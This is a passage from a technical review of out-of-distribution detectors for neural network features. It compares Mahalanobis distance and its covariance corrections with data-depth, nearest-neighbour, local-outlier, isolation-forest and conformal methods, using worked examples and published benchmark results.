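An estimate that has an inverse can still be a bad one. Suppose n inputs come from a Gaussian with d features, and the detector uses their sample mean and sample covariance (with divisor n − 1). For a new input from the same Gaussian,

E[D²] = (1 + 1/n) · d(n − 1)/(n − d − 2).

With n samples and d features, the inverse of a sample covariance matrix is too large on average by a factor of (n − 1)/(n − d − 2), and the error in the estimated mean multiplies the expected D² by a further 1 + 1/n. With 768 features and 1,000 samples, the expected D² is about 3,340, compared with 768 for the exact covariance.

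This cannot be detected from the average D² of the training inputs, which is d(n − 1)/n, or 767, however bad the estimate is. Each training input contributed to the covariance matrix and so raised the estimated variance in its own direction from the mean. For Gaussian data, *Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality* (2019) gives the exact distribution of a training input's distance: nD²/(n − 1)² follows a Beta distribution with parameters d/2 and (n − d − 1)/2. A Beta variable cannot exceed 1, so no training input in this example can have a D² above 998.

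For new inputs, D² follows a different distribution, a scaled beta-prime. *New insights into the statistical properties of M-estimators* (2017) states this result for complex-valued Gaussian data. In the example, D² is about 767 ± 19 for training inputs and about 3,340 ± 360 for new ones. The chi-squared threshold of 833.6, meant to give 5% false alarms, would flag almost no training inputs and practically every new one.

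The errors matter most in the directions with the lowest estimated variance. The smallest eigenvalue of a sample covariance matrix is the variance in the direction where the sample happens to vary least, so on average it is too low, just as the largest is too high. If the true variance is 1 in all 768 directions, 1,000 samples give estimates that range from about 0.015 to 3.5. New inputs still have variance 1 along the direction estimated at 0.015, so that direction adds about 65 to their D² on average, instead of 1.

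The false alarm rates that Rippel and colleagues measured on industrial images fit this account. With the enlarged training set, the rate was 5.8% with only the high-variance components, 13.5% with all components, and 18.9% with only the low-variance components that held the last 1% of the variance.

The unequal errors change the ranking of inputs, and therefore AUROC, because they let a few directions picked by chance dominate the sum. Scaling every D² by the same factor would change neither. For example, if OOD inputs have the same covariance as the ID inputs but their mean is at a D² of 100 from the ID mean, the exact covariance gives an AUROC of 95.5%. An estimate from 1,000 samples gives about 79%, even though both groups are perfectly Gaussian.

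For small shifts, the gap between the average ID and OOD scores, measured in standard deviations, is multiplied by about √(1 − d/n). The table applies this to BERT-base with 10,000 training inputs and one Gaussian.

| | One layer | 12 layers concatenated |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 768 | 9,216 |
| Average D² of a new ID input | 832 | about 118,000 |
| Share of the gap that remains | 96% | 28% |
| Samples needed to keep 90% of the gap | about 4,000 | about 48,500 |

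These figures hold for any true covariance matrix, because D² is still affine invariant when the matrix is estimated. Concatenation can still help at 10,000 samples, but only if the extra layers more than triple the true gap. Averaging the 12 layers gives the same figures as using a single layer, so this kind of sampling error cannot explain why a detector does worse with averaged layers.

The average D² of held-out ID inputs helps distinguish a poor covariance estimate from non-Gaussian features. When samples are plentiful, this average is about d whatever the shape of the distribution, so a value far above d indicates a poor estimate. Heavy tails widen the spread of D² around its average. The covariance should be estimated from inputs the network was not trained on, since training may have pulled the features of its training inputs towards their class means.

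If the features are Gaussian, the threshold can be corrected exactly. *Class Distillation with Mahalanobis Contrast* (2025) adds the new input to the sample before computing the mean and covariance, then takes the threshold from the Beta distribution. This requires more samples than features. The correction doesn't change AUROC, because the D² computed with the new input included always increases with the D² computed without it.

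### Features that repeat each other

More data cannot make the covariance matrix invertible when some features are exact linear functions of others. Suppose a detector appends the logits to the feature vector x from which the network computes them. The logits are Wx + b, so the combined vector is a linear function of x plus a constant, and it is Gaussian whenever x is. But with 768 features and ten classes, the combined vector has 778 entries and varies in only 768 directions, so even its exact covariance matrix has no inverse. Rounding errors tend to turn the ten zero eigenvalues into tiny positive or negative numbers, so the software may return an inverse with enormous entries and no warning.

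The pseudo-inverse solves this case. It inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and gives the other directions a weight of zero. This discards no information, because ID and OOD inputs pass through the same W and b, so no input can deviate in the ten missing directions. The resulting D² equals that of x alone.

Colombo and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector did worse with the last layer and logits combined than with the last layer alone. If the logits were a linear function of the last layer's features, adding them would not change a correctly computed D², so the drop would have to come from numerically inverting the covariance matrix, not from a non-Gaussian shape. This reasoning does not apply if the classifier has a nonlinear step between the last layer and the logits, as some BERT implementations do.

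The pseudo-inverse is a poor remedy when the zero eigenvalues come from a shortage of samples. It gives zero weight to directions in which the training inputs didn't vary, but OOD inputs can deviate in those directions, and the score then misses those deviations. Also, if there is one mean and the number of samples n is no larger than the number of features, every training input gets the same score, D² = (n − 1)²/n, unless some of the samples are redundant.

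### Tied covariance, shrinkage and the ridge

Sharing one covariance matrix across classes is the easiest way to get more samples per estimate, but it assumes that the classes have equal covariances. Ahuja and colleagues measured how much this assumption can hurt detection. Across their image tests, some of which used images altered to fool the classifier, estimating a separate covariance for each class raised AUROC by an average of 1.5 points at the output layer, 6.0 points one layer earlier and 9.0 points two layers earlier. Mixtures of several Gaussians per class gave no consistent further gain, and Ahuja and colleagues suspect that the additional parameters were too hard to estimate.

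Shrinkage moves the estimate part of the way towards a simpler matrix. The usual form is

Σ_shrunk = (1 − ρ)Σ + ρvI,

where I is the identity matrix, v is the average of the estimated variances and ρ is between 0 and 1. In the example with a true variance of 1 everywhere, setting ρ = 0.1 raises the lowest estimate from 0.015 to 0.114, which cuts the weight of that direction from 65 to 9. The highest estimate barely changes, from 3.5 to 3.3. The Ledoit–Wolf method calculates the ρ that minimises the expected squared error of the covariance matrix. That is a sensible target, but a different one from the best inverse or the best AUROC. Shrinkage of this form works best if the true variances are not too unequal.

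Talur and colleagues compared four estimates on three collections of user requests. The table gives AUROC in per cent. The uncorrected estimate uses the pseudo-inverse where necessary, the diagonal estimate ignores all correlations, and the fixed estimate sets ρ = 0.1.

| Dataset | Samples | Uncorrected | Diagonal | Fixed shrinkage | Ledoit–Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad classes | 15 | 71.4 | 94.8 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
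| SNIPS, 5 classes | 25 | 76.6 | 90.5 | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| ROSTD, 12 classes | 60 | 85.1 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
| CLINC150, 150 classes | 750 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| CLINC150, 150 classes | 1,500 | 96.1 | 95.7 | 96.1 | 96.0 |

The corrections made a large difference with 60 samples or fewer and almost none with 750, even though 750 samples are still too few for the covariance matrix to be invertible. They also did not fully make up for the lack of data. On ROSTD with 12 classes, shrinkage reached 94.4%, while the same kind of network reached 98.9% with a covariance estimated from 30,000 sentences.

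Ignoring correlations did no harm in these tests, but it lowered AUROC in Rippel and colleagues' work on defects. At the best layer of their EfficientNet-B4, an image classifier, AUROC was 82.9% with Euclidean distance, 85.1% with a diagonal covariance and 96.7% with a full covariance and Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. With concatenated layers, a diagonal covariance would also discard every correlation between layers, so D² would be the sum of the separate layers' D² values.

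A ridge term, such as the 0.01 in PaDiM, adds a constant ε to the variance in every direction, which caps the weight of any direction at 1/ε. Shrinkage has nearly the same effect, apart from an overall scale factor, but its constant depends on the data.

Both remedies break affine invariance, because the added constant is large relative to the variance of small-scale features and negligible relative to that of large-scale ones. Take two uncorrelated features from different layers, each with variance 0.01. Without the added constant, each would contribute 1 to the average D², whatever its scale. With a constant of ε = 0.01, each contributes 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. Multiplying the second feature by 10 raises its variance to 1 and its contribution to 0.99, while dividing it by 10 instead lowers its contribution to 0.01.

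Once a detector regularises the joint covariance of the layers, their relative scale affects the result. In a model such as GPT-2, whose later layers produce vectors with much larger norms, a ridge mainly reduces the influence of the early layers. Standardising every feature first removes this dependence, but it is also a choice about how much weight to give each layer.

### Reducing the number of dimensions

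Estimating the covariance of a shorter vector takes fewer samples. Ahuja and colleagues first averaged groups of four neighbouring values in very large layers, then kept the principal components that held 99.5% of the variance. This removed up to 90% of the dimensions and made it practical to fit a separate covariance for each class.

Dropping low-variance components helps only if OOD inputs stand out in the high-variance directions, and in Rippel and colleagues' experiments they did not. At their best layer, dropping the lowest-variance components, which together held 1% of the variance, lowered AUROC from 96.7% to 93.4%, while keeping only those components gave 96.1%. Keeping only the components with the last 0.01% of the variance reduced 272 features to about 16 and still gave 89.6%.

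Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, found the opposite with three large pretrained image models, none of which they fine-tuned. They drop the lowest-variance directions and keep either 95% or 99% of the within-class variance, using a rule based only on the eigenvalues of the training data. Over four training datasets and two kinds of OOD data, this beat both Euclidean and ordinary Mahalanobis distance in 22 of 24 comparisons. The gain over ordinary Mahalanobis distance reached 7.8 points of AUROC with ImageNet as training data and clearly different OOD images. With the other three training datasets, it was about one point at most.

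Sampling error probably doesn't explain most of that gain. The models produce between 512 and 768 features, and ImageNet has over a million training images, so sampling error would inflate D² by less than 0.1% if the features were Gaussian. Bolluyt and Comaniciu argue that D² magnifies noise in directions the new dataset hardly uses. If so, the problem comes from how D² weights directions, and a perfect estimate of the covariance would not fix it. Because the results conflict, no fixed rule for discarding low-variance directions is safe.

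### A Gaussian on three concatenated layers

The image inspection method *PaDiM* shows that a Gaussian on concatenated layers can work with surprisingly few samples. Defard and colleagues developed it for MVTec AD, which contains photographs of 15 kinds of products and materials, with about 240 normal training images of each. Their smallest network, a ResNet18, produces 64, 128 and 256 features in its first three blocks, or 448 after concatenation. PaDiM fits one Gaussian per position, so a test image gets one distance per position.

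With 240 images, the sample covariance at each position has a rank of at most 239, so at least 209 of the 448 directions have an estimated variance of zero. PaDiM's ridge of 0.01 gives each of these directions a weight of 100, the highest possible, whereas a pseudo-inverse would give them no weight. The ridge suits this task if defects show up in directions where normal products hardly vary, as Rippel and colleagues found on the same images.

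The joint Gaussian located defects with a pixel-level AUROC of 97.1%. The three layers alone reached 94.8%, 95.7% and 95.7%, and summing their scores gave 96.0%. The sum leaves out only the correlations between layers, so modelling those correlations raised the AUROC by 1.1 points, even though the covariance matrix was far from fully estimated.

PaDiM also works with far fewer features, but how they are chosen matters. Defard and colleagues picked 100 of the 448 features at random and reached 96.7%, whereas the first 100 principal components reached 93.5%. With 200 dimensions, the figures were 97.0% and 95.7%. Random selection ignores variance, so it does not systematically remove the low-variance directions as PCA does. It works because neighbouring features carry much of the same information, and it would be riskier if a few features held most of the signal.

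To decide whether an image contains a defect, PaDiM uses the highest distance at any position. With a larger network, EfficientNet-B5, this gave an AUROC of 97.9%, compared with 95.8% for Rippel and colleagues' method, which sums separate distances from each layer of an EfficientNet-B4. Because the networks differ, this comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of concatenation than the one with ResNet18.

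These conditions are easier than those of a text classifier. Each Gaussian describes one kind of product at one position, and the objects in MVTec AD are centred and aligned. When Defard and colleagues rotated and cropped the images at random, the pixel-level AUROC of a version with 550 features fell from 97.5% to 92.2%, though it still outperformed the two other methods they tested that way.

*Visualization for Multivariate Gaussian Anomaly Detection in Images* (2023) addresses the shortage of samples by fitting a single Gaussian to the vectors from all positions. On a grid of 56 × 56 positions, 240 images supply about 750,000 vectors for one covariance matrix. Vectors from the same image resemble each other, so the effective number of independent samples is smaller. The single Gaussian also doesn't capture what is normal at each position.

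PaDiM was still in use in 2026. Anomalib, an open-source library for anomaly detection, implements it, and *Continual Visual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* tests both PaDiM and a lighter version for small devices. Recent Mahalanobis detectors for classifiers mostly take a different approach. Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++ and Bolluyt and Comaniciu's ReMaD both use a single layer and change how its features are scaled or weighted.

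## Scores that assume no distribution

"Distribution-free" has two meanings in this field. It can describe a score that fits no parametric family, such as the Gaussian, to the features, or a false-alarm rate that holds whatever distribution the normal inputs come from. A detector can have either property without the other.

Sjögren and Trygg (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding*, fit a flat subspace to a layer's features and measure how far a new input lies from it. If the features were Gaussian, they could set the threshold from a chi-squared distribution. They think normality may be too strong an assumption, so they compare each distance with those of validation inputs instead. The held-out threshold for Mahalanobis distance described earlier works the same way. By contrast, a nearest-neighbour score with a guessed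 threshold uses no parametric model but gives no control over false alarms.

### Halfspace depth

Data depth measures how central a point is in a distribution. In one dimension, the depth of a value is the share of the data on its emptier side, so the median has a depth of about 0.5 and extreme values have depths near 0. The statistician John Tukey extended this to several dimensions in 1975. His halfspace depth is the lowest depth that a point x has along any direction u:

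D_H(x) = min over u of P(uᵀX ≤ uᵀx),

where X is a random draw from the data.

Along u, the data have a standard deviation of √(uᵀΣu), so x lies uᵀ(x − μ)/√(uᵀΣu) standard deviations from the mean. The largest value of that ratio over all directions is the Mahalanobis distance D. For Gaussian data, the halfspace depth is therefore Φ(−D), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In the earlier example with variances 4 and 1, the point (2, 0) has a depth of 15.9% and (0, 2) a depth of 2.3%. Halfspace depth thus ranks Gaussian data exactly as D² does, without a covariance matrix. Like D², it is also affine invariant, because an invertible linear map turns half-spaces into half-spaces, as *Spatial medians, depth functions and multivariate Jensen's inequality* explains.

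Cuesta-Albertos and Nieto-Reyes (2007), in *The random Tukey depth*, say that computing the minimum is very demanding even in low dimensions because it requires considering every possible projection. They propose taking the minimum over a limited number of random directions instead. *A Pseudo-Metric between Probability Distributions based on Depth-Trimmed Regions* (2021) describes how to do this for a whole dataset by projecting the points onto K random directions, ranking them along each one, and keeping each point's lowest rank.

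Sampling random directions is a poor way to find a minimum in a high-dimensional space. *Uniform convergence rates for the approximated halfspace and projection depth* (Nagy, Dyckerhoff and Mozharovskyi, 2019) derives how fast the worst error over all points shrinks as the number of directions m grows. For bounded data with a bounded density, the rate is (log m / m)^(1/(d−1)). With 768 features and a million directions, this expression is still 0.985.

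Computing the minimum exactly would not help much either, because every point outside the sample's convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains the sample, has a depth of zero. With 1,000 Gaussian training inputs and 768 features, even the true mean almost certainly lies outside the hull. Nearly all new inputs, both ID and OOD, would have the same depth of zero.

### Averaging over directions

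Ramsay (2017), in *Computable, robust multivariate location using integrated univariate ranks*, introduced a depth that averages over directions instead of searching for the worst one. Ramsay, Durocher and Leblanc (2019), in *Integrated rank-weighted depth*, developed its theory. The integrated rank-weighted (IRW) depth of x is

D_IRW(x) = E[min{F_U(Uᵀx), 1 − F_U(Uᵀx)}],

where U is a uniformly random direction and F_U(t) is the share of the data whose projection onto U is at most t. To approximate it from n training vectors:

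1. Draw m random directions, each by dividing a vector of d standard normal numbers by its length.
2. Project the training vectors and x onto each direction.
3. For each direction, find the share of training vectors at or below x and the share above it, and keep the smaller share.
4. Average the m results.

A low depth indicates an unfamiliar input. The computation is proportional to m × n × d and requires no matrix inversion. Colombo and colleagues compute a separate depth for each class and use the one for the network's predicted class.

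Averaging over directions addresses both faults of halfspace depth. The score no longer depends on a single direction, and a point outside the convex hull still gets a positive depth because its projection falls among the data in many directions.

Clémençon, Mozharovskyi and Staerman (2023), in *Affine invariant integrated rank-weighted statistical depth*, give an example small enough to work out exactly. The training points are (−1, 2), (3, 3) and (2, 1). Projected onto any direction, a new point falls either between the training points, where its depth is 1/3, or beyond them all, where its depth is 0. The point (0, 1) falls beyond them for directions between 45° and 90° and for the opposite directions, which together make up a quarter of the circle, so its IRW depth is ¾ × ⅓ = 0.25. The point (3, 2) also has an IRW depth of 0.25.

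Doubling the second coordinate of every point, as a change of units might, changes the depths to 0.216 for the first point and 0.284 for the second, so two equally central points no longer tie. IRW depth stays the same when all features are shifted, rotated or rescaled by a common factor, but it depends on the scale of each feature relative to the others. As with Euclidean distance, a layer with much larger features would dominate the depth of a concatenated vector.

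Colombo and colleagues write that IRW depth relies on no distributional assumption. It doesn't fit a parametric family to the data, and unlike D² it doesn't require finite variances. But it does assume that the data have one centre. Suppose a feature takes values close to −1 in half the training inputs and close to 1 in the other half. An input at 0 is unlike any training input, yet it has the highest possible depth. Its D² is 0, so Mahalanobis distance also fails to flag it.

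Mahalanobis distance is itself a depth after a change of scale. Colombo and colleagues point out that

D_M(x) = 1/(1 + D²)

is the Mahalanobis depth, which is 1 at the mean and falls towards 0 far away. It gives 0.5 for the point (2, 0) and 0.2 for (0, 2). Since it always falls as D² rises, it ranks inputs in the same order and has the same AUROC. The difference between IRW depth and Mahalanobis distance therefore lies in how each measures centrality, since both are depths.

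### What IRW depth measures in hundreds of dimensions

An approximate calculation shows how IRW depth ranks inputs when there are many features. The calculation is elementary and is not a published theorem. It assumes that the variance is not concentrated in a few directions and that the data look roughly Gaussian when projected onto almost any random direction.

The variance of the data along a random direction u is uᵀΣu. Its average is tr(Σ)/d, and under the first condition it rarely strays far from that average. The training data therefore have almost the same spread along nearly every random direction. The projection of a fixed point, uᵀ(x − μ), varies from one direction to the next like a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation ‖x − μ‖/√d. Dividing by the spread of the data puts x at rZ standard deviations from the centre, where Z is standard normal and

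r = ‖x − μ‖/√tr(Σ).

The depth is then the average of Φ(−r|Z|) over Z. This equals the probability that a second, independent standard normal variable N falls below −r|Z|. The pair (Z, N) is equally likely to point in any direction of the plane, and the condition picks out a wedge with an angle of 2 arctan(1/r) out of 2π. Therefore

D_IRW(x) ≈ arctan(1/r)/π.

The average of r² over the training data is 1, so a typical input has r ≈ 1 and a depth of 0.25. At r = 2 the depth is about 0.15, and at r = 5 it is about 0.06.

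This expression depends on x only through x's Euclidean distance from the mean, so IRW depth ranks inputs roughly as Euclidean distance does. Replacing D² with IRW depth removes the whitening as well as the Gaussian assumption.

*On the quality of randomized approximations of Tukey's depth* (2023) applies a theorem of Bo'az Klartag to halfspace depth. If the data are isotropic and log-concave (roughly, with a single peak and light tails) and have many dimensions, most low-dimensional projections are close to Gaussian. This supports the second condition for that broad group of distributions. The theorem doesn't cover heavy-tailed features. Their depth values are different, but the ranking stays the same as long as the projections have the same symmetric shape in nearly every direction, because the depth still falls as r rises.

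Real networks can violate the first condition. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's image classifier, nine components accounted for about 70% of the variance. If those nine contributed equally, the variance along a random direction would vary by about a third, and the depth would depend on where x lies as well as how far away it is.

Gaussian features with a known mean and covariance show how much the loss of whitening can matter. Suppose 100 features have variance 1 and another 668 have variance 0.01. One group of OOD inputs has twice the normal variance in the 668 small features. Another has 30% more variance than normal in the 100 large ones. The approximate AUROCs are:

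| Where OOD inputs vary more | Euclidean distance, and so IRW depth | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| 668 low-variance features | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 100 high-variance features | 90% | 70% |

The Gaussian model is exactly right in both rows. IRW depth does better in the second row because it gives the 668 uninformative features little weight.

The calculation also shows why the method needs many directions. At r = 1, the depth along a single random direction is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, so averaging over m directions gives a standard error of about 0.144/√m. The true depths of inputs from an isotropic Gaussian have a standard deviation of about 0.113/√d, so the error is small by comparison only if m is much larger than d.

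Clémençon and colleagues chose m = 100d directions after testing Gaussian data with up to 50 features. With 50 features and 5,500 directions, the Kendall correlation between depth and density rankings was at least 0.93, where 1 means identical rankings. The approximation predicts about 0.92. For one layer of BERT-base, their rule requires 76,800 directions, so projecting each new input takes 59 million multiplications, compared with about 0.6 million for D². Detecting OOD inputs far outside the data takes fewer directions because their depths differ more from those of in-distribution inputs.

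### Restoring the whitening

Clémençon and colleagues make IRW depth affine invariant by whitening the data first. They estimate Σ, compute a whitening matrix W, and replace each random direction U with WᵀU/‖WᵀU‖. Ranking the original data along that direction gives the same order as ranking the whitened data along U.

After whitening, tr(Σ) is d and Euclidean distance becomes D, so the approximation turns into

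D_AI-IRW(x) ≈ arctan(√d/D)/π.

This again falls steadily as D rises. For elliptical data, the two scores agree exactly in ranking in any number of dimensions if the covariance is known and the average covers all directions, because the contours of an affine-invariant depth are then the same ellipsoids as the density's. Any difference in AUROC between them must therefore come from features that are not elliptical or from the approximation. Comparing D², IRW depth and its affine-invariant form on the same features would help separate the effect of whitening from that of the Gaussian model.

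Whitening brings back the problem of estimating Σ. Clémençon and colleagues prove an error bound that grows without limit as the smallest eigenvalue of Σ approaches zero. When the matrix has no inverse, they recommend regularising it or reducing the dimension. In a test with two features, whitening with the sample covariance made the depth ranking break down once outliers exceeded 1% of the data, while plain IRW depth was much more robust.

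On ten standard anomaly-detection datasets with 3 to 166 features, the affine-invariant version had a higher AUROC than plain IRW depth on seven and tied on three. The gain was 18 points on thyroid measurements and 16 on Musk, the 166-feature dataset. Whitening helped on these data, but the benchmark did not include Mahalanobis distance, so we can't tell whether averaging ranks over directions improves on whitening alone.

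### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Depth and D² both score an input relative to a centre of the data. A nearest-neighbour score instead uses only the stored training inputs closest to the new one. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) describes Mahalanobis distance as accepting inputs inside an ellipsoid around each class mean, and nearest neighbours as accepting a region made up of many small neighbourhoods. In the earlier example with training values near −1 and 1, the nearest-neighbour score correctly flags an input at 0.

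Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, use the following procedure:

1. Divide every training feature vector by its length and store the result.
2. Scale the new input's vector in the same way.
3. Compute its Euclidean distance to all stored vectors.
4. Take the k-th smallest distance as the score, and reject the input if it is too large.

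The k-th distance, r_k, gives a rough density estimate. If the data have a local intrinsic dimension of m, density is proportional to (k/n)/r_k^m. The score therefore responds weakly to density when m is large. With m = 20, halving the density increases r_k by only 3.5%.

The score assumes a lot about the metric. Scaling the vectors to unit length lowered FPR95 by 61 percentage points on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues found that ID inputs had longer vectors than OOD inputs, which put the ID inputs far from one another without this scaling. Their proof that the score gives optimal decisions also assumes that OOD inputs are spread uniformly over the region where ID density is low, which may not be true of real OOD inputs.

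The score also does no whitening. Before any scaling to unit length, the average squared distance from x to the training points is ‖x − μ‖² + tr(Σ). In a single cloud with many comparable directions, even the nearest neighbours are not much closer than average. For example, two draws from a standard Gaussian with 768 features are 39 ± 1 apart. In such a cloud, the score ranks inputs much as Euclidean distance from the mean does, so it differs from IRW depth mainly when the data form separate clusters or vary locally in few directions.

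Sun and colleagues compared the score with Mahalanobis distance on several networks. The table gives the average FPR95 over each group of OOD datasets. "Contrastive" networks were trained to place images of the same class close together.

| Training data and network | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 37.9% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10, contrastive ResNet-18 | 16.5% | 11.1% |
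| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 87.4% | 54.7% |
| ImageNet, contrastive ResNet-50 | 63.2% | 38.5% |

The averages combine mixed results. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Mahalanobis distance was better on three of five OOD datasets, including house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%), but much worse on photographs of places (83.5% against 47.8%).

Sun and colleagues attribute the gap on ImageNet to the Gaussian assumption, which they consider less realistic with 1,000 classes. They also report that the features of each class failed the Henze–Zirkler normality test, although large samples of real features nearly always fail such tests. Their comparison doesn't isolate the assumption, because scaling features to unit length also matters a great deal for Mahalanobis distance, as Müller and Hein later showed. The ResNet-50 also has 2,048 features for about 1,000 images per class, which is too few images to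 invert a covariance matrix fitted to a single class.

The score needs no training beyond storing the vectors, but for ImageNet these take up about 10 GB. Bolluyt and Comaniciu avoid nearest neighbours because comparing each input with individual stored samples can take a lot of computation. Sun and colleagues got almost the same FPR95, 54.3%, with a random 1% of the training images. They also reduced k from 1,000 to 10, which keeps k/n and therefore the expected r_k unchanged.

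More recent comparisons give conflicting results. *COMBOOD* (2026) finds nearest neighbours more accurate and faster than Mahalanobis distance on penultimate-layer features, whether or not the OOD images resemble the training data. However, even the plain Mahalanobis distance had a lower average FPR95 than nearest neighbours on the ImageNet models of Müller and Hein and of Janiak and colleagues. The studies used different networks, which may explain the conflict.

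Researchers outside image classification treat the choice of score as open. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) fits Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and three other detectors to the same features, then keeps whichever has the highest AUROC on each OOD dataset. This sets a demanding baseline for a new method, but the selection requires OOD data. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for networks that predict the properties of materials, has 17 detectors, including nearest-neighbour scores with k = 20 and k = 50, both computed on unit-length vectors. Vector length alone had an average AUROC of 50.0% in these networks, no better than chance, so scaling the vectors could not have discarded a useful signal.

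### Local outlier factor

A fixed distance can be normal in a loosely packed class and suspicious in a tight one. The local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing the density around an input with the density around its neighbours. It works in three steps:

1. Find the k nearest training inputs. For each neighbour y, take the distance from x to y or the distance from y to its own k-th neighbour, whichever is larger.
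2. Average these distances and invert the result to get the local density of x.
3. Divide the average local density of the neighbours by the local density of x.

A LOF value near 1 is normal, and a larger value marks an outlier. Suppose the members of a tight class lie about 0.1 from their neighbours, and those of a loose class about 1. An input at a distance of 0.5 from the tight class has a LOF of about (1/0.1)/(1/0.5) = 5, while an input at a distance of 1 from the loose class has a LOF of about 1. By nearest-neighbour distance alone, the second input would be more unusual. LOF can therefore handle classes that differ in overall spread, which violates the tied-covariance assumption, but it still measures distance without whitening.

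Szyc and colleagues recommend LOF over Mahalanobis distance, based on their simulation with exactly Gaussian data, described earlier. The simulation had as many features as training points per class, so a covariance matrix estimated from one class has no inverse. This suggests that Mahalanobis distance failed because there were too few samples. The simulation also favours LOF because the features were uncorrelated and had equal variance. Euclidean distance was therefore the correct metric, and LOF used it without having to estimate anything.

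On real images, the advantage was much smaller. Szyc and colleagues computed each score at several layers of a network and combined the results with weights tuned on OOD data. For a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against CIFAR-100 was 90.5% with Mahalanobis distance, 92.4% with LOF, and 93.2% with a version of LOF that fits each class separately and compares the angles between vectors. When the training data were ImageNet classes, Mahalanobis distance and ordinary LOF were within about half a point of each other on all three OOD datasets, for both networks tested. LOF took less work because it didn't require adjusting the test images' pixels.

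LOF did worse for Sun and colleagues, with an average FPR95 of 40.1% on their contrastive CIFAR-10 network, compared with 11.1% for nearest neighbours and 16.5% for a Gaussian score. The Gaussian score did far better than LOF on the same features, even though it made the strongest assumption about their distribution.

### Isolation forest

Isolation forest, which Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced in 2008, builds many random trees and uses neither distances nor densities. Each tree takes a small sample of the training data, splits it in two at a random value of a random feature, and repeats this on each part. An unusual point tends to end up alone after few splits, so the score is based on the average number of splits that a new input passes through.

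Each split uses one feature, so rescaling a feature doesn't change the scores, but rotating the axes does. The method therefore assumes that anomalies show up along individual features. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, the point (1, −1) has a D² of 10, but no single split separates it well from the rest.

Sample size matters less for a forest than for a covariance matrix, but the number of features matters more. With the usual 256 training inputs per tree, an input passes through at most eight splits in each tree. A forest of 100 trees therefore uses at most 800 features to score any one input, less than a tenth of the 9,216 in BERT-base's concatenated layers. If the signal is a small deviation spread over thousands of features, the forest will miss most of it.

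The method works well on ordinary tables of measurements. Its AUROC was within four points of that of affine-invariant IRW depth on seven of Clémençon and colleagues' ten datasets, and it ran much faster on the larger ones. On features from Sun and colleagues' contrastive CIFAR-10 network, its AUROC was only 77.0%, compared with 97.9% for nearest neighbours and 97.2% for the Gaussian score.

### Conformal p-values

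None of these scores comes with a false-alarm rate. The held-out threshold described earlier supplies one for any of them, and a conformal p-value expresses the same comparison as a number for each input. Call the n held-out normal inputs the calibration set. If higher scores are more anomalous, the p-value of a new input is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score)/(n + 1).

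If the new input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs, then the probability that p ≤ t is at most t, for every t between 0 and 1. Rejecting inputs with p ≤ 0.05 therefore gives at most 5% false alarms.

In the earlier example of 768 features with a multivariate t distribution, 19% of normal inputs have a D² above 1,000. The chi-squared distribution gives an input with a D² of 1,000 a p-value of about 0.00000003, which is low enough to flag it as OOD at any common threshold. With 999 calibration inputs, about 190 would have a higher D², so the conformal p-value would be about 191/1,000, or 0.19. This p-value is valid even though the detector still uses D² and the features are far from Gaussian.

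Only the new score's rank among the calibration scores matters, so D² and Mahalanobis depth give identical p-values. The size of the calibration set also determines the smallest possible p-value, which is 0.01 with 99 inputs.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, stress that the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, so the false-alarm rate with any single set may exceed the target. With 99 calibration inputs and a 5% target, about one set in 40 would give a true false-alarm rate above 10%. With 999 inputs, the true rate is typically within 0.7 points of the target. Bates and colleagues also construct larger p-values whose guarantee holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but these detect somewhat fewer outliers.

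Sharing a calibration set also makes the p-values of different inputs dependent, because an unusual calibration set shifts them all together. With n calibration points, the correlation between any two p-values is only 1/(n + 2), but the effect grows as more of them are combined. Fisher's method combines the p-values of a batch to test whether it contains any outliers. Bates and colleagues show that when the calibration set is large and the batch is three times its size, a Fisher test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%. P-values from different layers are dependent for a different reason, because they all describe the same input.

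Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate per input is low. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 495 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) therefore considers the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged inputs that are normal. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets its cut-off from the whole list of p-values, controls this rate even though the p-values depend on one another.

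None of these guarantees covers how many OOD inputs the detector will catch. In the example with 100 large and 668 small features, Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance can both have a valid 5% false-alarm rate. Euclidean distance then catches about 11% of the OOD inputs that vary more in the small features, while Mahalanobis distance catches nearly all of them. For OOD inputs that vary more in the large features, Euclidean distance catches about 60% and Mahalanobis distance about 19%. The calibration set contains only normal inputs, so it cannot be used to predict which kind of OOD input will arrive.

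## What experiments on combined layers found, and what could explain it

The idea that the Gaussian assumption may be too strong for combined layers comes from experiments on text classifiers that Colombo and colleagues published in 2022. The strongest detectors for such classifiers then measured Mahalanobis distance on the last layer. Colombo and colleagues credit *Revisiting Mahalanobis distance for transformer-based out-of-domain detection* (Podolskiy and colleagues, 2021) with the best earlier results of this kind, and used its method as a baseline. Their own detector, TRUSTED, averages an encoder's layers and computes IRW depth on the result.

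### The 2022 comparison

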